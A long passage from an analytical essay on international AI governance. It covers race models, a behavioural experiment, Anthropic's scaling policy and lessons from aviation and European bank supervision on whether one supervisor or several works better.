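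The model's main weakness is its assumption that one team wins and only the winner's precautions matter. That fits a race to a decisive invention better than an ordinary year in which several companies each release several models.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race between developers to study when it needs regulation. The simulated developers work through a series of rounds towards a large prize. They can follow safety procedures, which takes time and money, or skip them and move faster, but a developer that always skips them risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so successful behaviour spreads.

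In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income from each round. Suppose that skipping safety makes a developer *s* times faster and brings a setback with probability *p*. If both developers skip it, they reach the prize *s* times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would be better off being careful if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. If skipping safety makes them 1.5 times faster, for example, both would be better off being careful when the risk of a setback is above 33%.

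Careful behaviour spreads only when the risk is much higher. A reckless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a reckless one. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. Adding the two results together, the reckless developer wins three times as much, before counting its extra speed and risk. Careful behaviour therefore has the advantage only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% when *s* is 1.5.

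When the risk is above 78%, developers are careful on their own. When it is between 33% and 78%, they race even though they would all gain from slowing down, so regulation helps. When it is below 33%, the gain from speed outweighs the setbacks, so a rule that forced everyone to be careful would leave developers worse off. With more than two developers, the range in which regulation helps grows and the range in which developers are careful on their own disappears, because a single reckless competitor is enough to win the race.

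Han and colleagues simulated a long race, where income from each round matters more than a distant prize, and found that developers could be too careful. When risk was fairly low, the simulated developers settled on safe behaviour even though faster work would have produced more benefit, and stricter monitoring made the outcome worse. The same inspections could therefore be useful in a short race and wasteful in a long one, and a supervisor might not know which kind it was overseeing.

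These warnings about overregulation are based on a narrow measure of welfare, the average payoff of the developers in the race. Han and colleagues checked that their results for short races hold when the competitors share the loss from a setback, but the average leaves out people outside the race. If outsiders lost as much as the developer in each setback, caution would become worthwhile at a risk of about 17% instead of 33%. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, outsiders could lose far more than the developer, and even a small risk would justify a rule.

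Risk-taking also depends on whether regulation punishes recklessness or rewards care. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful developers can punish reckless ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them, but slow themselves down by doing so. If the punishment is severe enough to stop the race altogether, careful behaviour prevails wherever it benefits everyone. But punishment can also slow down useful work where the risk is low. In several scenarios, rewarding careful developers with shared knowledge or staff encourages safety without this side effect. An international body could offer a comparable reward, such as quicker reviews for companies with good records, but developers would have to value it more than the lead they gave up.

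A regulator may not need to influence every developer equally. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks in which a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Reckless behaviour was much less common than when every developer had the same number of competitors, and the paper suggests that regulators could influence the whole population through a well-connected minority. However, the simulations had at least 100 developers, while the frontier has only a handful, almost all of which compete directly with each other.

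### People playing the race

All these models make assumptions about how developers respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people respond. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. The final analysis covered 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won a bonus of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

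The risk fell only on the player who took it, and only if that player won or tied. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum chance (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) of losing everything earned in the race. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups, although the researchers had expected them to choose it less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict what they did.

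The prize may explain part of this. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the average length under its rules, and the opponent always plays safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins outright and can expect to earn about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 if it is 90%. Because even the smallest lead is worth so much, a large change in the maximum risk barely affects the decision to take one gamble.

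The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after their first results differed from their model's predictions. These players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, apparently by mistake.) South Africans made up 69% of the added group, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum.

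After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han explored what else might explain the players' choices. The best predictor in their main analysis was the opponent's last move. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were at an average position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. This effect was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.001 or 0.002, depending on the version) but just outside the usual 5% threshold in the model the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.057).

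The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This difference was barely significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to make another. These results are associations. A player's choice reflects the whole history of the game, so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of the opponent's last move.

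Several features of the game limit what it can show about companies. In the game, an unsafe choice could hurt only the player who made it, whereas much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. A company might therefore take more risks than the players did. It might also take fewer, because it has a reputation to protect and can be sued. A release decision also involves executives, engineers and investors who may disagree, and much more money than the game's maximum bonus of £5.

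The game also gave every player a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved alone or with a smaller prize. It had no supervisor either. The screen showed both players' choices after each round, whereas a real developer often has to guess whether its rival has cut back on testing. If companies respond to rivals as these players seemed to, a false rumour that a rival has cut back could be enough to start a race.

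### Anthropic's lead

Anthropic has written this reasoning into its safety policy. It once promised to hold back models it could not make safe. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The old policy set out the protections required at each level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), and it applied whatever other companies did.

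The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

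The new commitments to delay cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that all the competitors near this level have good safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs.

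The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. This matches the case in the two-developer example where the rival releases and waiting earns 30 instead of 50. Anthropic would lose most by promising to wait in this situation, which is also when outsiders might most want such a promise. In a clarification published in April, Anthropic (2026) said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

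Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would make the world less safe is strong if AI development resembles the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful team that drops out may hand victory to a careless one. The argument is weaker if every release adds its own risk, for example by giving criminals a capability they could not get elsewhere. In that case, one dangerous release is better than two, even if the company that waits loses money.

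The policy also leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead, and Anthropic has a financial interest in finding that lead small. Even if it judges honestly, Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in, because that depends on its competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards. An outside supervisor with access to several companies could know much more.

Anthropic has since gone further than the policy requires. On 19 October it said it would produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). By the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Competition therefore does not determine every release decision.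 But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and a rival that expects it to do so has little reason to pause its own releases.

The February policy says that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, deciding which ones must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It adds that if national governments do this separately, they should try to align their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

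## One supervisor or several: what theory predicts

Whether several supervisors are safer than one depends on how many of them a developer has to satisfy. Suppose three national supervisors test a dangerous model, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger and clearing the model. If all three must approve, the model gets through only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If any one approval is enough, the model gets through when at least one supervisor is wrong, which happens 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A single supervisor would clear it 20% of the time.

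Requiring more approvals also stops more safe models. The table adds results for safe models, assuming each supervisor wrongly blocks 10% of them.

| Rule | Dangerous model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three supervisors lets through fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single supervisor, because one supervisor's mistake is not enough to decide the outcome, but it requires three teams of testers.

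The choice between one supervisor and three with vetoes depends on how common dangerous models are and how much damage they do. If 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, a single supervisor releases one of them and blocks 9.5 safe models on average. Three supervisors with vetoes release almost no dangerous models (0.04) but block 25.7 safe ones. Having three is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does at least 17 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That seems likely for a model that could help someone start an epidemic but unlikely for one that gives bad tax advice.

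The type of product often determines which rule applies. One approval anywhere is enough for an open-weight model, because copies cross borders freely. If customers rent the model over the internet, each supervisor controls only its own market, and an American customer can attack a European hospital with a model that Europe has rejected. If a company uses a model only internally, the home country's supervisor may be the only one with authority over it.

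Adding national supervisors therefore does not necessarily add vetoes. If one international body replaced three supervisors and any one supervisor's approval had been enough, the chance of releasing a dangerous open-weight model would fall from 48.8% to 20%. If each of the three had held a veto, the chance would rise from 0.8% to 20%. If the international body instead left the home supervisor in place and required its own approval as well, the chance would fall to 4%, but the two would also block 19% of safe models.

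### Copying and the Boeing 737 MAX

These figures change a great deal if supervisors copy one another. Suppose that for half of all models the second and third supervisors adopt the first one's decision. When all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through 10.4% of the time instead of 0.8%, and the supervisors block 18.6% of safe models instead of 27.1%. When any one approval is enough, copying lowers the chance that a dangerous model is released from 48.8% to 34.4%, because the developer has fewer independent chances to find a supervisor who misses the problem.

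If the supervisors always copy, every rule gives the same result as a single supervisor. Even occasional copying makes three vetoes less effective, since copying on one model in ten more than triples the chance of releasing a dangerous model, from 0.8% to 2.7%.

Supervisors can also unintentionally repeat one another's mistakes. If all three use the same test for hacking ability and it misses a certain kind of attack, all three will miss that attack. In a system where every member country accepts one team's examination, the copying is complete and deliberate. This saves developers and governments a lot of work, but it makes everyone depend on that team.

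Aviation authorities relied on one another in this way with the Boeing 737 MAX. The authority in a manufacturer's home country certifies a new airliner first, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Other countries' authorities issue their own approvals, but for the MAX they relied heavily on the FAA's work. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to carry out many of the checks on its behalf, including much of the work on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor's reading. Many countries' approvals therefore rested largely on Boeing's assessment of its own design.

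MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft first, on 11 March, the day after the second crash. Indonesia followed the same day, and Britain and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA was still telling airlines on 11 March that the aircraft was airworthy, and the United States did not ground it until 13 March.

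Having several authorities did little to keep the MAX from entering service, but it helped after the second crash, because China could ground the aircraft in its own airspace without waiting for the FAA. A single world authority could have grounded every MAX on the first day or waited as long as the FAA did. The European regulator also stopped relying on the FAA's assessment. It reviewed the repaired aircraft itself and cleared it in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

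The MAX is only one case, and an unusually bad one. Authorities defer to one another over most airliners without disaster, and repeating every check in every country would be very expensive. The case does suggest that letting several authorities withdraw a product is useful, even if they share the work of approving it. The same would apply to AI models that customers rent, but not to open-weight ones.

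### Harm in other countries

Supervisors can also disagree even when none of them has made a mistake, because they consider the effects on different people. Suppose they all accept the following estimates of what a release would do.

| | At home | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Expected harm | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Net result | +4 | −9 | −5 |

A national supervisor that considers only its own residents approves the release because they gain 4, while an international supervisor that considers everyone blocks it because the world as a whole loses 5. Most of the harm falls on people outside the national supervisor's country, just as much of the harm from an early launch falls on people other than the developer.

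The international supervisor is stricter in this example only because of the figures chosen. If the benefit abroad rises from 5 to 15, the total benefit is 25 and the expected harm is still 20, so both supervisors approve the release. An international supervisor can also be more lenient than a national one. If a model brings a benefit of 4 and a harm of 6 at home, but a benefit of 20 and a harm of 5 abroad, the national supervisor blocks it and the international one approves it. Something like this could happen with a medical model if the developer's country already had good hospitals.

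A foreign supervisor with a veto can block releases that a single international supervisor would allow. In the original example, both would block the release. But if the benefit abroad were 12, the release would leave the world better off by 2 and people abroad worse off by 2, so the international supervisor would allow it and the foreign one would veto it. The developer's country could offer compensation, but governments would first have to agree on the figures, and nobody has reliable figures for frontier AI.

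Colliard (2017), in *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union*, models the same problem for banks. A supervisor discovers that a bank's loans may go bad. It can close them out early and recover most of the money, or let the bank keep them and risk losing all of it. A local supervisor ignores what happens to foreign lenders.

Suppose home lenders have provided 60 of the bank's 100 and foreign lenders 40. Closing the loans recovers 90, of which home lenders get 54. If the loans succeed, they are worth 120, with 78 going to home lenders and 42 to foreign lenders. If they fail, everyone gets nothing. A central supervisor closes the loans when their chance of success is below 75% (90 divided by 120), and the local one only when it is below 69% (54 divided by 78). The local supervisor becomes more lenient as foreign lenders bear more of the possible loss. If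 foreign lenders have provided 70 of the 100 and receive 73.5 if the loans succeed, the local supervisor's threshold falls to 58%.

This also shows that a central supervisor would make a difference only for banks with intermediate chances of success. Both supervisors leave a bank alone when its chance is 90%, and both act when it is 30%. Similarly, an international AI body would have little effect on how obviously harmless or obviously disastrous models are handled. It would matter for models whose risk is unclear, which are also the hardest to test.

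### Competing standards

National authorities may set weak standards even if they understand the risks, because strict standards put their own companies at a disadvantage. A banking regulator, for example, can require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which makes the banks safer but raises their costs. If one country relaxes this requirement, its banks can take customers from banks in another country, whose regulator then has a reason to relax its own. The two regulators are in much the same position as two developers who would both rather wait but release their models because each expects the other to.

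*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) presents a model in which competing regulators choose standards that are too low. A common regulator can raise them, but it loses flexibility if it must apply the same standard to countries with different needs. An earlier version, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), concludes that a common regulator is more likely to emerge when the countries are similar and their financial systems are closely connected.

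In their model, all countries prefer a common regulator only if its standard is higher than the highest any of them would set alone. If one country would require 8% and another 10%, a compromise at 9% leaves at least one of them worse off. With more than two countries, integration can also prevent a few of them from forming a union first, which may in turn prevent a wider agreement.

For AI, this means the United States, Europe and China might find it harder to agree on a body with rules midway between their existing ones than on a body stricter than all of them. I would not rely on this much, because the bank regulators in the model disagree over how to balance safety against profit, while the United States and China are also competing for military and political advantage. Each may care about its rival's losses as well as its own gains. The findings on similarity probably apply better to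 AI. Countries with similar companies and fears should find it easier to share a standard, which would favour a group of allies over a body that included both superpowers.

### A central body that depends on local inspectors

An international body that writes a strict standard might still need national supervisors to find out what companies are doing. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this arrangement for banks. In the model, banks with little of their owners' money at stake prefer risky investments. A local supervisor decides how much effort to put into inspections, and more effort makes it more likely to discover what a bank has done. Whoever holds the authority can then try to force an overly risky bank into safer investments.

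Intervening in a troubled bank can embarrass the local supervisor, because the bank got into trouble under its watch, or can mean losing a national champion. If the local supervisor keeps inspecting banks but a central body that cares less about these consequences decides when to intervene, the central body will intervene in banks that the local supervisor would have left alone.

This has two opposite effects on the local supervisor's effort. Some banks that met the old standard find the new one too expensive and risk being caught instead, so the number of risky banks to catch rises. But whatever the local supervisor discovers may now lead to an intervention it opposes, which gives it a reason not to look. If the two supervisors disagree only slightly, the local one looks harder and banks become safer. If they disagree a lot, it looks less hard than it did when it was in charge, and may stop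 looking altogether. In that case, even the central body would do better to return the decision to the local supervisor.

In Carletti and colleagues' numerical example, intervening costs the central body about half what it costs the local supervisor. Their model has three possible outcomes under centralisation, and the table shows the one with the most inspection.

| | Local supervisor decides | Central body decides |
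|---|---|---|
| Chance that an inspection reveals a bank's position | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Banks that ignore the standard and risk being caught | 8.8% | 35.2% |
| Average chance that a bank's investments pay off, after any intervention | 67.2% | 66.8% |

With no supervision, the average chance of success would be 66.7%. Supervision raises it very little in this example under either arrangement, and centralisation removes about two thirds of that improvement. The example shows that a tougher authority can make banks riskier, but not how often this happens, because Carletti and colleagues chose the figures to illustrate the possibility.

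An international AI body could easily run into the same problem. Suppose it could block a model but relied on the American testing office for evidence, and the American government did not want foreigners blocking an American product. Without lying or hiding anything, the office could run the required tests and investigate no further. Carletti and colleagues assume that the local supervisor honestly passes on everything it finds, so a supervisor that could also withhold evidence would make the problem worse.

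The usual remedy is to have the central body's own staff take part in inspections. In the euro area, European Central Bank (ECB) officials lead multinational teams that inspect the largest banks, and the ECB can take over direct supervision of smaller ones. Even so, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found in *Supranational Supervision* that Europe's central supervisor knew less about the banks than national supervisors did, though it was also less lenient.

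A supervisor may also cut corners simply to save money. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to build it safely, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. In the basic version, enforcing the rules changes a regulator's payoff by

−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

where *c* is the cost of enforcement, *x* the share of users who trust AI, *y* the share of developers who comply and *v* the cost of punishing one who doesn't. The result is always negative, so regulators neglect their job however severe the penalties for developers are.

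Governments could pay regulators a reward for each violation they catch, but this works badly once most developers comply. Suppose enforcement costs 2, punishing a developer costs 1 and 90% of users trust AI. If half the developers violate the rules, any reward above about 5.4 covers the regulator's expected costs. If only a tenth do, the reward must exceed about 23, because the regulator seldom catches anyone. If the reward is lower than that, regulators would enforce less, and developers would have less reason to comply.

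Alalawi and colleagues find that regulators can also become diligent if users refuse to trust systems that a negligent regulator oversees, provided that enforcement is not too expensive. This supports having several supervisors, since users could compare their records and avoid products overseen by the worst. The argument is less convincing because users cannot easily tell a good regulator from a bad one, and because a dangerous model can also harm people who do not use it.

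### How companies respond

Colliard's model gives another reason to hesitate before centralising all supervision, because companies have more to hide from a tougher supervisor. A bank can spend money to make inspections less likely to uncover its problems, for example by lobbying, hiring former supervisors or making its business harder to understand. It chooses how much to spend before it knows whether the next inspector will be local or central.

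Suppose a successful central inspection prevents losses of 10, while a successful local one prevents losses of 6 because the local supervisor lets more banks carry on. If all inspections are local, banks manage to defeat 20% of them. If all are central, banks try harder and defeat 50%. If half are central, they defeat 35%. The expected losses prevented per inspection are:

- 4.8 when all inspections are local (80% of 6);
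- 5.0 when all are central (50% of 10);
- 5.2 when half are central (65% of 8, the average of the two).

The mixture is best with these figures, and Colliard shows more generally that it can be best when the threat of central inspection increases hiding enough, but not so much that central inspection is useless. A frontier developer could hide problems by keeping worrying results out of written reports, or by not running tests whose results it would have to disclose. A body with the power to block releases would give it more reason to do both.

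Colliard also argues that supervisors should look ahead when deciding which banks to supervise centrally. Central supervision protects foreign lenders, so more of them lend to the bank, which makes central supervision more useful. A central supervisor that takes on only banks that already have many foreign lenders can miss a bank that would have attracted them under central supervision. An AI body that waited until a developer had customers in many countries would face a simpler problem, because its oversight might begin after the most important release.

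Companies can also change their legal structure. The home country supervises a bank's foreign branches, which are part of the parent company, while the foreign country supervises its subsidiaries there, which are separate companies. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) models what happens when one supranational supervisor takes over both jobs.

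If the bank keeps its existing structure, the new supervisor lowers the total cost to the public because it considers how decisions about one part of the bank affect the other. The failure of the bank Dexia shows why this could be valuable. Dexia needed a €6 billion bail-out in 2011 even though authorities in Belgium, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all supervised it.

In the model, if the bank responds by turning a subsidiary into a branch or a branch into a subsidiary, supervisors monitor it less. Turning a subsidiary into a branch lowers public costs and leaves society better off despite the reduced monitoring, while the opposite change raises public costs and leaves society worse off. The bank may also close its foreign business, which usually leaves society worse off.

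Calzolari and colleagues mention the Nordic bank Nordea, which turned its subsidiaries in Denmark, Finland and Norway into branches in January 2017. It later announced that it would move its headquarters from Sweden to Finland, which would bring it under the euro area's supervisor. This was a move towards central supervision, so a company that reorganises in response to a new supervisor is not necessarily trying to avoid it. The example shows that banks restructure, but not that supervision was the reason.

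### The case for and against centralising AI governance

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, approach the question through the history of international organisations. They discuss AI policy in general, from cyberwarfare to driverless cars, and say little about how a body would supervise particular companies, but most of their arguments still apply to such a body.

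The main attraction of a single supervisor is political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has had no comparable authority, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to amend it. A single AI body would be less likely to tell developers to publish safety research under one agreement and keep the same research secret under another.

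Centralisation also saves money and expertise. Separate organisations each need their own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce, and poor countries and charities can't afford to attend every meeting. The shortage of specialists matters particularly for testing frontier models, which few people outside the developers know how to do well.

However, large international agreements take a long time to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. If talks of that length had begun when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, they would have ended in September 2026. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow, because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments.

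A powerful body may also cope badly with capture or with problems its founders did not foresee. Companies need to lobby only one institution, and if it fails, everyone is affected and better proposals may be discredited. Separate institutions are unlikely to all fail at once. However, Cihon and colleagues point out that many institutions can favour powerful companies too, because they can afford to send representatives to all of them. These companies can also choose to deal with whichever institution is friendliest. Periodic renegotiation and fixed end dates for its mandate could make a central institution easier to correct, but a company might delay a contested release until the mandate expired.

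The hardest problem is the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations weak so that the American president could join without Senate approval. The United States joined and later left, but the obligations on the other members remained weak. An AI body faces the same trade-off, made harder because the countries with the most advanced developers are among those most likely to resist strict rules.

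Neither a strict body with few members nor a weak body with every country in it is good enough for open-weight models. The first could stop a release but would cover too few countries, and the second would lack the power to stop one. Cihon and colleagues suggest that governments might get further by splitting the subject into separate agreements, so that a major power could sign some and refuse others. The planned incident channel between the United States and China fits this approach, since neither country has to let an outsider block a release.

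## Europe's single supervisor for large banks

On 4 November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities, which kept the smaller ones. Both groups of banks remained under the same rules and continued lending to many of the same companies. Researchers can therefore compare how the ECB and national authorities apply the same rules to the same risk, which makes this the closest thing to an experiment on international supervision.

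European leaders agreed to create the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) in June 2012. National authorities had failed to coordinate when cross-border banks got into trouble during the financial crisis, and taxpayers had paid for the rescues. A bank comes under the ECB's direct supervision if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP.
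- It is one of the three largest banks in its country.
- Its assets exceed €5 billion and more than 20% of them are in other participating countries.
- It has asked for or received money from the euro area's rescue funds.

About 130 banks qualified for ECB supervision at the start, and they held more than four fifths of the euro area's banking assets. The ECB began supervising banks with 92% of banking assets in France, where three large banks dominate, and 67% in Germany, which has many small savings and cooperative banks.

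The ECB shares daily supervision with national authorities. The team for each large bank includes staff from the home country's authority and from other euro-area countries where the bank does significant business. The head of the team cannot come from the bank's home country. According to Haselmann and colleagues, the ECB underestimated how many people it would need, so at first the teams for the smaller of these banks often consisted of national supervisors led by one outsider. For those banks, the handover changed who led the supervision and who made the final decisions more than it changed who examined the files.

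### Measuring leniency

Risk weights help determine how much capital, or owners' money, a bank must put into its lending. If a bank lends a company €100 million and the loan has a risk weight of 47%, the loan counts as €47 million of risk-weighted assets. A bank that must hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets needs €4.7 million for this loan. With a lower risk weight, it could lend more using the same capital, but would have less capital per euro lent to cover losses if borrowers stopped paying.

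Many large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. The most important figure in these models is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Supervisors approve the models, review them annually and can demand more cautious ones. Two supervisors applying the same rule can therefore require quite different amounts of capital for the same loan, and researchers can use the difference to measure how lenient each supervisor is.

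A method called difference-in-differences measures how much risk weights changed at large banks and at small ones after the handover in November 2014, then subtracts one change from the other. Looking only at large banks before and after the handover would not be enough, because the economy changed too. Comparing the two groups only after the handover would not account for the fact that they had always differed.

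Haselmann and colleagues applied this method to 43 German banks that used their own models, 29 of which had moved to ECB supervision. The average risk weight rose by 5.7 percentage points at the banks that moved and fell by 1.2 points at those that stayed with national supervisors, a difference of 6.9 points. Attributing the difference to the ECB means assuming that average risk weights would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Most disagreements about the SSM's effects concern whether this assumption is reasonable.

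### The same borrower at two banks

The difference could have arisen because the large banks' customers got into trouble after 2014 while the small banks' customers prospered, rather than because of supervision. To rule this out, Haselmann and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans from 2008 to 2017 to find companies that had borrowed both from a bank that moved and from one that stayed.

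If a machine manufacturer with a loan from each bank loses its biggest customer, both loans become riskier and both banks should raise their risk weights. If only the bank under the ECB does so, the manufacturer's troubles cannot explain the difference.

In the simplest analysis, risk weights rose by 7.3 percentage points more at the banks that moved. Comparing loans to the same company in the same quarter raised the estimate to 9.9 points, and also allowing for lasting differences in how each bank treated each company lowered it to 7.1 points.

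The banks that moved had an average risk weight of 47% before the handover, so an increase of 7.1 points is about 15%. The bank in the earlier example would need €5.4 million of capital for its loan instead of €4.7 million. (The paper puts the necessary increase in capital at about 7%, apparently because it treats percentage points as per cent.)

Losses on these loans did not change noticeably compared with losses at the other banks, so the higher risk weights seem to reflect a stricter assessment of much the same loans.

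The banks that moved also raised their stated default probabilities for the same companies by 4.1% compared with the other banks, which would take the average of 1.70% to about 1.77%. Comparing estimates for the same companies is a useful check because a company's chance of default should not depend on which bank estimates it. This increase is too small to explain a 15% rise in risk weights. Most of the rise probably came from other figures in the models, such as the loss a bank expects if the borrower defaults.

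The German authorities had apparently been more lenient with large banks before the ECB took over their supervision. From 2012 to 2014, the banks that would later move to ECB supervision reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same companies, although the large banks' loss rates were 0.6 percentage points higher. The gap in risk weights disappeared after the handover.

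Haselmann and colleagues considered two motives for this favouritism. Supervisors might have wanted to protect the local economy, in which case they would probably have been gentlest with troubled banks. Or they might have served their own interests, since large banks can offer better jobs and spend more on lobbying. Banks with high losses received no special treatment, so the researchers favoured the second explanation.

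The evidence for capture is indirect because the researchers observed no lobbying or job offers. Supervisors may instead have trusted large banks' more elaborate models too much.

The gap in loss rates between large and small banks also disappeared after the handover. That is hard to reconcile with the main analysis, which showed no change in loss rates at large banks relative to small ones. The results may differ because the main analysis covered only loans made before the handover, while the later comparison may have included new ones.

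### What the models lost

Haselmann and colleagues also tested how well the banks' models distinguished companies that later defaulted from those that did not. They used a score that is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Larger banks that moved to the ECB | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| Banks that stayed with national supervisors | 0.518 | 0.585 |

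The models of banks under national supervisors improved, while those of the larger banks under the ECB got slightly worse, mainly at distinguishing between the safer borrowers. The larger banks also began to give borrowers more similar default probabilities, with the spread of their estimates narrowing by 6% compared with the other banks.

A supervisor that knows less about individual borrowers might well demand caution about all of them, which would raise risk weights and make them less informative. The loss of information was small, though, and even after the handover the larger banks' models were more accurate than those of the banks that stayed under national supervisors. The banks that stayed also had more room to improve, so their progress may owe little to their supervisors.

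### Stricter measurement and less risk

A higher risk weight requires a bank to hold more capital for the same loan. This makes the bank better able to survive a default and the loan less profitable, but it does not make the loan safer. To find out whether the banks the ECB supervises also took less risk, researchers have to look at what those banks lent and to whom.

Haselmann and colleagues found that banks that moved to the single supervisor cut their lending by about 10% relative to other banks lending to the same company. Their lending to the quarter of companies most likely to default fell by a further 15% compared with lending to safer companies. In new loans, the estimated reduction for risky borrowers was 44%. The banks that moved also sold many of their riskier corporate bonds, which smaller banks bought.

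These percentages measure one group of banks relative to another, so they can exaggerate how much lending disappeared. Suppose a company has borrowed €100 million from each of two banks, then moves €5 million from the bank the ECB supervises to the other. The first bank now lends €95 million and the second €105 million. The difference between them is about 10%, but the company's total borrowing has not changed.

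Something similar happened in Germany. After the handover, total lending by the banks that moved to the single supervisor stayed roughly constant, while lending by the other banks grew strongly. The share of risky companies' loans held by smaller banks rose by about 6%.

Borrowers could not replace all the loans they lost. Companies that had borrowed only from banks that moved to the new supervisor ended up with 8 to 10% less debt than companies that had borrowed only from banks that did not move. Their sales were 4 to 5% lower and they employed 2.5% fewer people. This suggests that the new supervisor reduced some lending, though the figures do not measure how many of the lost loans would have gone bad.

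In Germany, the large banks became safer by holding more capital against the same loans and by making fewer risky ones. The effect on the whole banking system is less clear. A small bank's failure usually does less damage than a large one's, so spreading risky loans among small banks could be an improvement. But these banks may be worse at managing such loans, and they answer to the more lenient supervisor.

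### Loans in other countries

One country with an unusual number of small banks may not be typical. In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019) combined loan registers from 15 European countries, with more than 280 million observations from mid-2012 to the end of 2017. They measured a borrower's risk by the share of its debt that was more than 90 days overdue, and separated the countries hit hardest by the sovereign debt crisis (Italy, Portugal and Spain) from the rest of the euro area.

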